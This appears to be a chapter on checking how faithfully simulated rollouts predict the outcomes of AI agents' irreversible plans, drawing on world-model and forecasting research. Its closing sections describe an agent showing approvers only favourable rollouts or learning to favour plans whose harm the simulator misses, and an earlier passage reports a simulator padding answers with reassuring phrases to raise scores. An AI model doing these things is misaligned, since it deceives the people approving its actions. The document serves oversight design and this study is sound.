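An automated reviewer may correctly count 100 permanent losses in 5,000 simulated nights and still be wrong about the risk, because the count applies to the shop only as far as the simulator behaves like the shop's real systems. Fidelity is how closely a set of rollouts matches what would happen if the agent carried out the plan, and it depends first on where the rollouts come from.

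### Four sources of rollouts

| Source | What it gets right by construction | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the real system | How the software responds to each command | Anything the copy leaves out, such as live orders, outside services and worn disks |
| A hand-built simulator | The rules its designer wrote down | How often each failure happens, and any failure the designer didn't think of |
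| A world model trained on records of similar systems | Nothing, though it has many real responses to learn from | Rare events, and systems unlike those in the records |
| A language model asked what would happen | Nothing, though it knows a lot about software in general | The state of this particular system |

A copy is the most faithful of these, but it doesn't produce varied outcomes by itself. Ten migrations on the same copy under the same conditions will usually end the same way. To make corruption appear one time in ten, someone has to know what causes it and reproduce that cause. Testing on real software can also be slow and risky. *Computer-Using World Model* points out that desktop programs are largely predictable, but undoing an action isn't always possible and one mistake can ruin a document.

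The two random draws in the database example are a very small hand-built simulator. It combines the 10% and the 20% correctly, but its results are wrong if either figure is wrong.

The last two sources overlap. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a language model may pick up some knowledge of how the world works just from learning to predict text. Further training on records of actions and their results makes it better at predicting consequences.

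### Predicting the next response

In 2024, researchers mostly tested language models by asking them to predict a single change in a small text game or on a web page. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that accuracy in this work was often limited and that the tests rarely covered whole runs.

Li and colleagues tested both prompted and specially trained models in five text environments. Each model received the true history of a run and the next action, and a prediction counted as right only if it matched the real response exactly:

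| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Small model trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| Text games | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shopping | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Calls to software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The small model was far better because it had learned from at least 40,000 records of each environment. A shop about to migrate its only customer database has far fewer records of earlier migrations, so the prompted columns are probably the better guide to its situation.

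*Qwen-AgentWorld* tested newer models more broadly, with 2,170 predictions across seven kinds of software. A judge model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it on five qualities. The team combined these into a score out of 100, which is not the percentage of correct predictions. The best model, which the team had trained for the purpose, averaged 58.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 without such training. Factual correctness was the weakest of the five qualities, and no model scored above 38 on web searches, where the content changes constantly. More recent models would probably do better.

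The judge required an exact match for predictions such as the result of a calculation. For files and software already on the machine, it checked only whether the prediction was plausible, because a simulator has no access to those details. This matters for approvals because the state of the shop's backup is one of them. A simulator could wrongly report that the backup is sound and still get full marks.

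The Qwen Team also noticed that its model learned during training to add reassuring phrases, such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The team countered this partly by checking some predictions with fixed rules. A confident tone in a rollout is therefore not evidence that the step would work.

Predicting screens raises similar problems. *Computer-Using World Model* presents a system for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint in which one model describes what an action will change and another edits the current screenshot to match. In one test, agents chose their next action from the real screen and then from the predicted description. The two choices matched 56% of the time for one agent and 47% for another. In an automated check, the text in the predicted screenshots was 72% accurate, which is too low for someone who needs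 to read the figures in a simulated spreadsheet.

Agents that could see predicted screenshots for several actions before choosing one still completed slightly more of their tasks. GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 45.6% to 47.2%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 39.0% to 41.9%. All four agents did worse with both the written description and the screenshot than with the screenshot alone, possibly because the two sometimes didn't match.

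### How errors build up

A rollout strings many predictions together. If a simulator gets each step right with probability $r$, and errors at different steps are independent, a run of $n$ steps is wholly right with probability

$$r^n$$

If a simulator predicts each step with 95% accuracy, a 20-step rollout is entirely correct only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, that rises to 82%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 20 steps right, the simulator would need 99.7% accuracy per step.

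Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose half of all plans are routine and the simulator never makes a mistake on them, while the other half are unusual and it gets each step right 90% of the time. Average accuracy per step is still 95%, but about 56% of 20-step rollouts are now entirely correct. Someone approving an unusual plan, however, has only a 12% chance of seeing an entirely correct rollout.

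One wrong step also makes later ones more likely to go wrong, because the simulator treats its own earlier output as the history of the run. *WALL-SS* (X Square Robot Team, 2026), a paper on a simulator that generates robot videos, describes small errors growing into larger ones about which objects are where and what the robot has already done. The team tries to reduce this by training the simulator on flawed histories, including ones the simulator generated.

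*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long predictions about websites and desktop software, using three language models that are now a few generations old. When the models picked which of two screens would come next, they were right 77% to 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they wrote out a whole procedure, it matched the correct one only 50% to 65% of the time. Giving them relevant tutorials raised this to between 85% and 95%, partly because the correct answers also came from tutorials. The test had only 40 cases.

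Tutorials also seemed to help agents finish tasks. One of the models completed 39% of a set of desktop tasks when it simulated its options with tutorials, compared with 31% under an earlier simulation method without them, although the two methods also differed in other ways. With tutorials, agents could simulate about three steps ahead, rather than two, before results got worse, but the database migration has more steps than that.

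Li and colleagues tested whole runs differently. They let agents complete tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They report a consistency ratio:

$$\frac{\text{success rate of the simulated runs when replayed for real}}{\text{success rate of the same agent working in the real environment}}$$

With one of the two simulators they trained, the average ratio was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.92 for text games, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.67 for online shopping. The ratio shows whether simulated practice produces usable plans, but not whether a plan that succeeded in simulation also succeeds in reality. The second question matters more to an approver, and the success rates behind the ratio help to answer it. In the text games, GPT-4o mini succeeded in every simulated run, but only 69% of those runs succeeded when replayed in the real environment,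 so an approver who trusted the simulator would also have approved the 31% that failed.

Starting a simulation with real information can prevent much of the inaccuracy. The shopping simulator's main weakness was that it invented search results. When the researchers started it with real ones, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Before simulating the migration, an agent could likewise look up the size of the tables, the free disk space and the date of the last successful restore without changing anything on the system.

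### Simulating before an irreversible step

One of Li and colleagues' experiments closely resembles an approval. In their online shop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so the agent simulated the checkout first and bought the product only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, all seven agents chose the right product more often, by 1 to 16 percentage points. More checks sometimes reduced the gain.

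However, an accurate simulator doesn't always improve an agent's results. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact clone of their environment, in games, navigation and robot tasks. Averaged across the tasks, six of the nine did worse with the clone than without it, one did the same, and two improved by one or two percentage points. Agents often kept simulating and replanning without making progress, and forcing them to simulate every action made the results even worse.

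The agents in that study had to decide when to simulate and what to do with the result. In the shopping experiment, a fixed rule determined both. This favours building the simulation into the approval request at a set point, rather than letting the agent decide whether a plan needs it. The same may be true of human approvers, but neither study included any.

### The right ending for the wrong reason

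A rollout can contain mistakes and still be useful. If a simulated migration finishes at 1:50 and the real one finishes at 2:05, the approver is no worse off. In the text games, the trained simulator matched the real response exactly only 71% of the time, so by the formula above, just 3% of ten-step runs would be entirely correct. Yet most of the simulated runs worked when replayed, partly because the same situation can be described in different words.

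Robotics researchers therefore often ask the simpler question of whether a rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real run. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) calls this outcome preservation. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) likewise uses agreement with real results as its main measure of a robot simulator. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) notes that a realistic video is of little use if it doesn't follow from the robot's actions.

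*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports a direct test. The researchers fed the recorded actions from 105 real robot runs into a world model, and people judged whether each generated video ended in success. The published rates work out as follows:

| | Video shows success | Video shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real run succeeded | 3 | 6 |
| Real run failed | 7 | 89 |

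The model got the ending right in 92 of the 105 runs (88%), fewer than the 96 that always showing failure would have gotten right. Its overall success rate was close to the real one, with ten successes in the videos and nine in reality, but seven of the ten successful videos came from runs that had really failed. Errors like these can cancel out in the percentage, but an approver who reads individual rollouts needs each one to be right.

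Other simulators overestimate success. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested 240 action sequences for a two-armed robot, using a conventional physics simulator as the reference. Existing world models tended to show the robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. The trend line through their results implies that a robot that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. The smaller error is still more than three times the 2% risk in the database example.

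Even a rollout that ends the same way as the real run may not be enough, because an approver can change a plan as well as refuse it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked in *WorldFailBench* whether seven world models also reproduced why and when robots fail. In one example, the real robot picks up a cloth and drops it, but the simulated robot reaches for the laundry basket instead. Both runs fail, but the real failure calls for a better grip and the simulated one for better planning. On a set of two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best tracked overall success, were also poor at showing at which stage of a task each robot control program tended to fail.

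The equivalent for the shop would be a rollout that correctly ends in permanent loss but wrongly shows a full disk as the cause. The approver would have the agent free up space and then approve the revised plan with the backup still untested. Rollouts are supposed to show an approver what to fix better than a bare percentage does, so errors about causes undermine their main advantage.

### Whether repeated runs vary enough

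Ten believable rollouts can mislead an approver if the simulator produces rare outcomes less often than they really occur. Running more rollouts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct this bias.

The tests of language models described above can't reveal it, because they compare one prediction with one real response. They can even favour a simulator with too little variety. Suppose a migration works 90% of the time. A simulator that always predicts success will match the real result 90% of the time. A simulator that predicts success in 90% of its runs, as it should, will match only

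$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

of the time. A developer who trains a model to earn high scores for matching recorded responses therefore pushes it towards always predicting the most common result.

Ordinary training on text rewards a model for getting frequencies right, but companies then train their chat models further to give answers that people rate highly. This tends to concentrate the model's answers on a few typical ones. For example, chat models asked for a random number between 1 and 10 tend to pick 7 far more than a tenth of the time. Telling the model to make 2% of rollouts end in data loss doesn't solve the problem, because each rollout is normally a separate request with no record of how the earlier ones ended.

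A setting called temperature can narrow the range further. A language model gives each possible next word a probability $p_i$, and a temperature of $T$ changes this to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At lower temperatures, likely words become even more likely. *Qwen-AgentWorld* ran every model in its benchmark at 0.6, which is reasonable for a test of single predictions. But suppose a model has exactly the right probabilities for the migration, and a single word decides how the night ends:

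| Outcome | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean migration | 90% | 98.1% |
| Two-hour outage | 8% | 1.7% |
| Permanent data loss | 2% | 0.17% |

The risk of permanent loss falls from one night in 50 to about one in 580, even though the model hasn't changed. In practice, many words contribute to the outcome, so the effect is harder to predict.

Robot simulators can also respond too weakly to changed circumstances. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, made a robot much less likely to succeed. On the two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the simulators' responses to these pairs understated the change in the success rate. If a simulator of the migration had the same fault, it might show similar results whether the disk was half full or nearly full.

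Designers can correct some of this. Setting the temperature to 1 removes the distortion in the table, but not the effects of training. Designers can also ask the model to list the possible endings with their probabilities in a single answer, then have ordinary software draw from the list. The rollouts will then vary as much as the listed probabilities imply, although those probabilities may be wrong.

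The most dependable method is to have ordinary software make the random draws instead of the language model. In the database example, the software makes the two draws and adds the results to the prompt, so the language model only has to work out what follows. *Qwen-AgentWorld* supports this, since its prompts can include instructions that set conditions, such as the shortage of disk space in the earlier example. The frequencies can then come from records of past migrations and restores. But this method covers only the uncertainties that someone has listed.

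More varied training data can help too, though not reliably. Li and colleagues first trained a simulator of science experiments on runs by a single agent, and then on the same number of runs by four agents. The consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o mini, which wasn't among the four, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was.

### When one model writes both the plan and the rollouts

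Suppose the agent leaves out the step that pauses the shop because it wrongly believes its copying tool blocks new orders while it runs. If the same model then simulates the plan, its rollouts will probably show orders stopping at 1 a.m., and none will show orders going missing during the copy. The approver sees ten runs that agree because they are all based on the same mistaken belief.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model holds a false belief that leads to a particular mistake. If ten separate simulators each had an independent 20% chance of making that mistake, all ten would make it about once in ten million cases. When all ten runs come from one model that applies its beliefs consistently, the chance that they all contain the mistake is 20%, and it would still be 20% with 1,000 runs.

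Qian and colleagues found a related problem when models answered questions about images with the help of a video generator. A model would often form a guess and prompt the generator to illustrate it. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible video that matched it, and the model became more committed to its mistake. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing guesses and comparing them with what the model can observe. For the migration, the simulator could run one version in which the tool blocks orders and another in which it doesn't. The approver would then see that the plan depends on which is true.

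There is little evidence for the obvious remedy, which is to use a different model as the simulator. In *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026), agents planned 24 tasks involving software tools entirely in simulation and then carried out the plans. In the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did the planning, and the simulator was either GPT-OSS-120B itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6, or a small model trained to simulate tools. The small model gave the lowest overall scores. With a simple planning method, simulating with Claude led to a better overall score than simulating with GPT-OSS-120B, 42.4% against 37.5%. With a more elaborate method that searched through many possible plans, simulating with GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better, at 44.8% against 42.8%. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Two different models may also share a false belief if both learned it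 from the same outdated documentation.

In the same experiment, agents that planned in simulation, without real feedback, chose more suitable settings for their tools but met only 31% to 39% of the tasks' requirements. An agent that acted, saw the real response and adjusted met 47%. It made more failed calls, which is acceptable when a failed call does no harm but not when it deletes a database.

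Giving the model facts from outside is a more promising remedy than using a second model. Mei and colleagues used the same model as planner and simulator in all their main tests, and their agents still did better with tutorials. For the migration, the relevant page of the copying tool's manual might be enough to correct both the plan and the rollouts. If the manual is unclear, the agent can copy a small test table while another program tries to write to it, and find out within a minute whether the tool blocks new orders.

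## How to check rollouts against what happens

After an approved plan has run, someone can compare the outcome with what the rollouts predicted. If the rollouts gave a 10% chance of corruption and the migration then corrupted data, the forecast may have been poor, or the shop may have been unlucky. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) make this point about weather forecasts in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* A single outcome can't reveal the true odds behind it, so reliability can only be judged across many forecasts.

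Meteorologists have decades of practice checking simulated futures against what happens. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and score the resulting set of simulations, called an ensemble, against the weather that follows. Their methods apply fairly directly to rollouts, but there are fewer outcomes to score against because many plans never run, whereas every weather forecast can be checked within days.

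### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Evaluators can check calibration by taking the plans whose rollouts implied about a 10% chance of trouble and counting how many ran into it. If the rollouts are well calibrated, about one in ten will have run into trouble. A reliability diagram extends this check to every level of risk by plotting the observed frequency of trouble against the forecast.

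The stated risk should come from the thousands of rollouts the software ran, not from the ten on the screen, where a single loss makes a 2% risk look like 10%. Dirkson and Buehner note that small ensembles can look overconfident in this way even when they come from the right distribution.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose corruption occurs in 2% of migrations from new disks and 18% of migrations from worn ones, and the shop runs equal numbers of each. A simulator that gives every migration a 10% risk is calibrated, but an approver can't use it to see which migrations are riskier. A simulator that gives 2% for new disks and 18% for worn ones is also calibrated, and it is sharper. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are, and recommends making forecasts as sharp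 as possible while keeping them calibrated.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no event, it is

$$(f-y)^2$$

where $f$ is the stated chance and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose one migration in ten corrupts data. A forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.01 on nine migrations and 0.81 on the other, an average of 0.09. One who always says 0% averages 0.10, and so does one who always says 20%. The sharper simulator, with its 2% and 18%, would average about 0.084.

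If the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The first part comes from uncertainty about the outcome and is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The penalty is zero only when $f=p$, so a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by stating the chance they believe is right. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

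The Brier penalty for misjudging a rare outcome is tiny. If the true risk is 6%, a simulator that says 2% has an expected score of 0.0580, against 0.0564 for one that says 6%. An engineer looking at average Brier scores would probably not notice that the first simulator understates the risk threefold. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes such errors much more heavily. As Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*, predicting a zero chance of something that can happen gives an expected score of minus infinity. Estimating the risk by counting failures among the rollouts will often produce such zeros, so anyone using the logarithmic score needs a rule that keeps the probability of every possible outcome above zero.

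### The rank histogram

Other predictions are quantities, such as how long the shop will be offline. Suppose the agent regularly replaces servers, which always causes some outage, and nine rollouts of one replacement give these lengths in minutes:

> 62, 75, 84, 95, 104, 113, 126, 140, 171

Nine values leave ten gaps, counting the open-ended ones below 62 and above 171. If the real outage lasts 133 minutes, it falls in the eighth gap. In general, with $m$ rollouts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a real value $y$, the gap is

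$$r = 1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[x_i<y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x_i<y]$ is 1 if rollout $i$ is below the real value and 0 otherwise. If reality behaves like one more draw from the simulator, the real outage is equally likely to be the shortest of the ten values, the longest, or anything in between. Each gap then has a chance of

$$P(r=k)=\frac{1}{m+1}=\frac{1}{10}$$

A rank histogram counts how often the real value lands in each gap. After 100 server replacements, each gap should hold about ten. A slope means that the rollouts are consistently too short or too long, and a dome means that they vary too much. A U shape means that the rollouts are too alike, so reality keeps landing beyond the shortest or longest of them. For instance, if outages follow a bell curve and the rollouts have the right average but only half the real spread, the real value falls outside all nine rollouts about 48% of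 the time, when it should do so 20% of the time. (In the database migration, most outages last zero minutes, so many values tie, and the software has to break the ties at random.)

Good simulators can fail this test badly. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) examined 83,220 forecasts for weather stations in Germany, each made up of 50 runs from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The real wind speed should have fallen within the range of the 50 runs 96% of the time but did so only 43% of the time, and the histogram was strongly U-shaped. Forecasters use past errors to correct such ensembles statistically, which requires a long record of outcomes.

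If a short record is divided among ten gaps, each gap holds only a few outcomes. According to *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020), three bins show slopes, U shapes and domes as well as many bins do, but two bins can't reveal a wrong spread. A designer with few outcomes could use eight rollouts, which make nine gaps, and merge the gaps into three equal groups. The method also assumes that the cases are independent, but five plans delayed by the same network failure are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

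Rollouts can be wrong even when the histogram is flat. Gneiting and colleagues retell an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are always too low, and the third's are too spread out. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, the histogram was almost flat, although every forecast was wrong. A simulator that overestimates outages for small databases and underestimates them for large ones could also produce a flat histogram. Drawing a separate histogram for each kind of plan would reveal these errors, but it would require more plans.

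Dirkson and Buehner also warn that tuning an ensemble to pass such tests can make its forecasts worse. A developer who sees a U-shaped histogram and adds random variation to every rollout may flatten it even though the simulator still models the system incorrectly. Developers can also check whether rollouts that agree more closely are more accurate. *Xaurora* (2026), a paper on an AI weather model, sorts forecasts by how much the ensemble members disagree and tests whether the errors grow in proportion. An approver who is reassured by ten similar rollouts is assuming that this relationship holds.

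### The energy score

A whole rollout contains several quantities at once, and the energy score compares a set of them with what happened:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert x_i-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Here each $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing one rollout, $y$ lists the same measurements for the real run, and the double bars mean the distance between two lists. A lower score is better. The first term is the average distance from the rollouts to the real run. The second lowers the score when the rollouts differ from each other, so that a set isn't penalized merely for including more than one possible future.

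Suppose half of all nights end with no outage and no lost orders, written (0, 0), and the other half end with a three-hour outage and 400 lost orders, written (3, 4) in hours and hundreds of orders. The distance between the two outcomes is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. A set with one rollout of each kind has an average distance of 2.5 from the actual outcome on any night. Subtracting its credit of 1.25 gives a score of 1.25 every night. A set with two (0, 0) rollouts scores 0 on good nights and 5 on bad ones, an average of 2.5. The varied set gets the lower, better average score because it matches the real odds.

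The example treats an hour offline as equal to 100 lost orders, and a designer has to choose equivalences like this before scoring. The formula above also penalises small random sets. *STIPP* (2026), which forecasts weather in the French Alps, uses a "fair" version that divides the second sum by $2m(m-1)$ instead of $2m^2$. This removes the effect of the number of runs, so a designer can compare a set of ten with a set of 50.

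Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects errors in how quantities move together. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) cites evidence that the score is insensitive to such errors, and adds a second score based on the differences between pairs of quantities. In the simulations of *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), the energy score was the only measure that clearly separated the true model from every alternative. This disagreement matters for rollouts because one reason to show whole runs is that they can reveal linked failures. For the few combinations of failures that could be disastrous, a designer can avoid the dispute by treating each combination, such as "the copy is corrupted and the backup is unusable", as one event with its own Brier score.

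These scores are computed from numbers, so a language model's written rollout has to end with fixed fields such as outage length, orders lost and rows missing. Consequences that appear only in the prose are not scored.

### How many plans it takes

Suppose the rollouts imply a 2% failure rate, but the true rate is 6%. An operator who counts failures among 100 executed plans would expect two and could raise an alarm at five or more. If the rate really is 6%, the alarm sounds about 72% of the time. If the rollouts are right, it sounds falsely about 5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases:

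| Rate implied by rollouts | True rate | Executed plans | Failures that trigger the alarm | Error caught | False alarm if rollouts are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 100 | 5 | 72% | 5% |
| 2% | 6% | 200 | 8 | 92% | 5% |
| 2% | 3% | 100 | 5 | 18% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 100 | 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,000 | 5 | 72% | 5% |

An approver who allows five plans a day reaches 100 approvals in four working weeks. Reaching 2,000 takes 400 working days, and by then the developer will probably have replaced both the agent and the simulator. A vendor could reach 2,000 in a day by pooling records from thousands of customers, but the average might not reflect the risk for one shop with an old disk. Outcome records can show a user that a 2% risk estimate is badly wrong, but almost no single user will have enough records to check an estimate of 0.1%.

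Nearly the same alarm works when plans have different stated risks. If the stated risks of 100 plans add up to two, about two should fail. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that total, as they do in Hamill's example. The figures also assume the operator checks the record once, after a fixed number of plans. Checking after every plan makes a false alarm more likely, so an operator who does this needs a test that stays valid no matter when they stop. Wan and colleagues describe such tests as standard outside robotics.

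### Refused and changed plans

Only plans that run produce outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this problem in bail decisions. A court can't learn whether a defendant would fail to appear unless the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes don't represent all defendants. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains a version long known to medical researchers as verification bias, in which a test's measured accuracy can be misleading when only some patients have the definitive examination.

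In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes how missing outcomes affected work for a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that the software would have rejected, repayment records showed whether the officer's decision was right, but there were no such records for loans the officer had rejected and the software would have approved. Rollouts have the same problem. An approver who allows a dangerous plan because rollouts made it look safe may discover the error. But if rollouts make a safe plan look dangerous, the approver refuses it, and there is no outcome to check the rollouts against.

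The gap can also hide rollouts that understate risk. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans and its rollouts imply a 2% risk of failure for each, but 80 plans have a 1% risk and 20 have a 26% risk, for an average of 6%. Approvers who know the system refuse 15 of the 20 riskier plans. The remaining 85 plans produce about two failures, or 2.5%, so the rollouts look accurate. If the company therefore replaces the approvers with its simulator, the failure rate will more than double.

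Statistical adjustment can't reliably fix this, because approvers act on things that aren't in any log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about judges. Without further assumptions, the evidence gives only a range for the failure rate. In the example, two of the 85 executed plans failed, and anywhere from none to all of the 15 refused plans might have failed, so the failure rate for all 100 is between 2% and 17%.

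A second problem is that a correct warning can look like a false alarm if it leads people to change the plan. Suppose the rollouts show data loss from a bad backup, the approver asks for a test that finds the fault, and the migration then goes well. A naive log would count the warning as a false alarm. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) analyse self-defeating forecasts like this, including a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts measures that keep cases down. They propose making forecasts conditional on what people do. An approval system would forecast outcomes for the original and revised plans separately, and score only the forecast for the plan that ran.

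This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. An approver who reads about a disastrous run may approve the plan unchanged but stay up to watch it, and that wouldn't appear in the log.

There is a way to measure whether rollouts improve decisions even though refused plans never run. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomise which cases come with advice. Applied to approvals, the reasoning goes like this. Let $G$ be the unknown share of plans that would succeed if run. The share of plans that approvers wrongly refuse is

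$$G - P(\text{approved and succeeded})$$

Random assignment makes $G$ the same on average with and without rollouts, so it cancels when we compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 plans. Without rollouts, approvers allow 950, of which 900 succeed and 50 fail. With rollouts, they allow 920, of which 890 succeed and 30 fail. The rollouts prevented 20 failures but led approvers to refuse ten more plans that would have succeeded. We can calculate both differences without running any refused plans.

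Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received a risk assessment in a random selection of cases. The judge agreed with the assessment's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown them, but made no fewer errors. An approval trial would need to count changed plans separately, since treating them as refusals would ignore the main benefit that rollouts might have.

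### Filling the gaps in the record

An operator can run refused plans in a copy of the system to get some of the outcomes that would otherwise be missing, without risk to the real one. This works best for plans that stay inside software the operator controls, since a plan that emails customers or moves money can't run fully in a copy. Failures caused by anything the copy leaves out also won't show up.

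An operator can measure some of that error by running approved plans both in the copy and in reality. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, a robotics method that pairs a few real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated results by the average difference. If 5% of approved plans fail in reality but only 3% fail in the copy, the operator would add two percentage points to the copy's estimate for refused plans. Refused plans are unusual, though, so the copy may miss more failures among them than among approved plans.

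The operator could instead run, for real, a small random share of the refused plans that are easy to undo. If it runs one in 20, each result counts 20 times. Nobody should do this with a plan that might destroy a database.

Replaying past cases is much faster. The operator gives the simulator an old plan and the state of the system just before it ran, then compares the rollouts with the known outcome. An operator can test a new simulator on thousands of old plans on its first day. D'Amour notes that software suits this kind of test because its inputs are on record, whereas nobody can rerun a person's past decision with different advice. But the archive contains only plans that someone allowed to run, so replay still has the selective-labels problem. And if a language model was trained on the incident report, or the saved state includes a file written after the crash, the simulator can take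 the outcome from there instead of predicting it.

The third remedy is to score intermediate steps. Each rollout can predict how long the copy takes, how many rows arrive and whether the check passes. With 20 steps each, 100 plans can yield up to 2,000 results, and plans that someone stopped halfway still contribute the steps they completed. Steps within one plan tend to go wrong together, so these results contain less information than results from 2,000 separate plans. As with benchmark accuracy, good step scores don't guarantee that the rollouts predict the final outcome correctly.

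Checking individual steps is most valuable for risks too rare to count directly. Suppose a 0.1% risk of data loss comes from a 2% chance of corruption and a 5% chance that the backup is unusable. The operator can check the first figure against ordinary migrations and the second by restoring backups. A hundred of each would reveal large errors in either figure. But neither set of tests would reveal whether the two failures tend to happen together, which could raise the risk to as much as 2%.

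If a second model judges whether a step matched its prediction, that model needs checking too. Wan and colleagues report that one such judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated robot videos and real recordings, because of flaws the world model introduced.

### When the agent chooses the rollouts

All of these checks assume that the approver sees unselected draws from the simulator. If a plan has a 10% risk of failure, ten unselected rollouts will contain no failure 35% of the time, by the missed-event formula. But an agent that draws 50 rollouts and shows the best ten can almost always show ten without a failure. Even if the risk of failure were 80%, it could do so 56% of the time.

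This can happen without any intention to deceive. An agent may discard a run that looks like a simulator error, or rerun a set that seems unusually bad. Revising the plan can have the same effect. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a migration, each with a 10% risk of failure, simulates each ten times and proposes the version with the fewest failures. More than 99.9% of the time, at least one version will have no failures, so the approver will see ten clean runs of a plan no safer than the others. Simulation is a sensible way to improve a plan, so designers shouldn't forbid it, but the approver needs new rollouts drawn after the plan is final.

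Four safeguards address different parts of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The interface draws the rollouts | Choosing among draws | False statements about the system in the simulator's input |
| A separate world model | The agent writing its own forecast | Choosing among that model's draws, and shared blind spots |
| Random seeds fixed in advance | Redrawing until the set looks good | Adjusting the plan to suit seeds that the agent knows |
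| A log of every draw | Hiding how many runs took place | Simulations that ran outside the logged system |

The most effective way to keep an agent from selecting which sampled outcomes people see is to have the interface do the sampling. The agent submits its plan, and software that it can't control locks the plan, reads the state of the system directly, calls the simulator and displays the results.

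A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same draws. Fixing it in advance stops both the interface's operator and the agent from redrawing after a bad set of rollouts. But if the agent learns that the ten seeds used for the display never produce a full disk, it can drop the step that frees up space and still look safe. The operator should therefore commit to the seeds in advance but keep them secret until the plan is locked. Language-model services don't always give identical output for identical seeds, so the log has to store the rollouts themselves.

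A log of the draws deters selective display only if a person or program reads it. The interface can do this automatically and print "10 of 10 draws shown" or "10 of 50 draws shown" above the runs. Showing only some of the draws can be legitimate, since a designer may deliberately show one rollout from each part of the distribution, but the rule for choosing them should be fixed before the draws are made.

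An agent can still learn in training to favour plans whose harm the simulator can't predict. Wan and colleagues suggest a check for robots that would also work well here. Operators would rescore the plans that passed the usual simulator, using a panel of simulators that the agent has never trained against, and track the share that the panel rejects. If that share grows during training, the agent is learning to satisfy the usual simulator. The same training can undo earlier calibration, since past plans no longer resemble the ones that the agent now proposes.

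### Scoring a forecaster that wants approval

If the agent supplies the probability itself, a strictly proper score such as the Brier score guarantees an incentive to report it honestly only when the agent has no interest in the decision beyond its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. A forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

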